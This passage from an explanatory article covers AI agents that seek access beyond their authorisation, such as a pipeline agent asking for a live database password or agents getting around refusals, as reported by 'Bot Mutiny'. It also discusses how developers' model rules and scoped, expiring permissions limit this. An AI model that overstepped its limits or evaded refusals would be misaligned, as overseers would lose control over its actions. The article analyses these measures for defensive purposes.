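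If the company can't enforce a refusal, granting narrower access may be safer than refusing. For instance, letting the agent work on a copy of the database gives it less reason to look for a way into the real one. This is only a temporary solution, because an overseer who keeps granting access for fear that the agent will get around a refusal no longer controls the decision.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the cases it described. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and new ones may differ. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

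### What developers tell their models about resources and scope

AI developers also try to train models to respect limits even when nothing enforces them. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, handle its tools and access responsibly, and not seek power in unauthorised ways. If Claude is denied a permission or meets another obstacle, it should be especially careful before concluding that the restriction doesn't apply. Claude is free to report that it can't do the task as specified.

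The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more explicit about resources. It prohibits models from pursuing extra compute, data or credentials as goals in themselves. When a model works independently, it must keep to an agreed scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the tools it may use, the costs and side effects it may cause, and when it should check with the user. The scope must also include a time limit or similar stopping point, and the model must stop there unless the user approves an extension.

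The ban on accumulating resources wouldn't prevent most of the problems in this section. The pipeline agent requests the database password because having it would help finish the task, whether or not capable AIs tend to seek resources for their own sake. OpenAI's scope rule applies, but it works only if somebody has said whether the live database is in scope. Anthropic's constitution deals more directly with what to do after a refusal, though it leaves more to the model's judgement.

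Neither document can replace enforcement. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic acknowledged in October that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient, at least in the short term. But overseers can use OpenAI's description of a scope as a template. For the pipeline, once a trial on a copy succeeds, the company could let the agent read the sales records and change three tables until Friday evening. It should then give the agent's database account only those permissions, with the same expiry time, so that the agent can't exceed the scope even if it misunderstands it.
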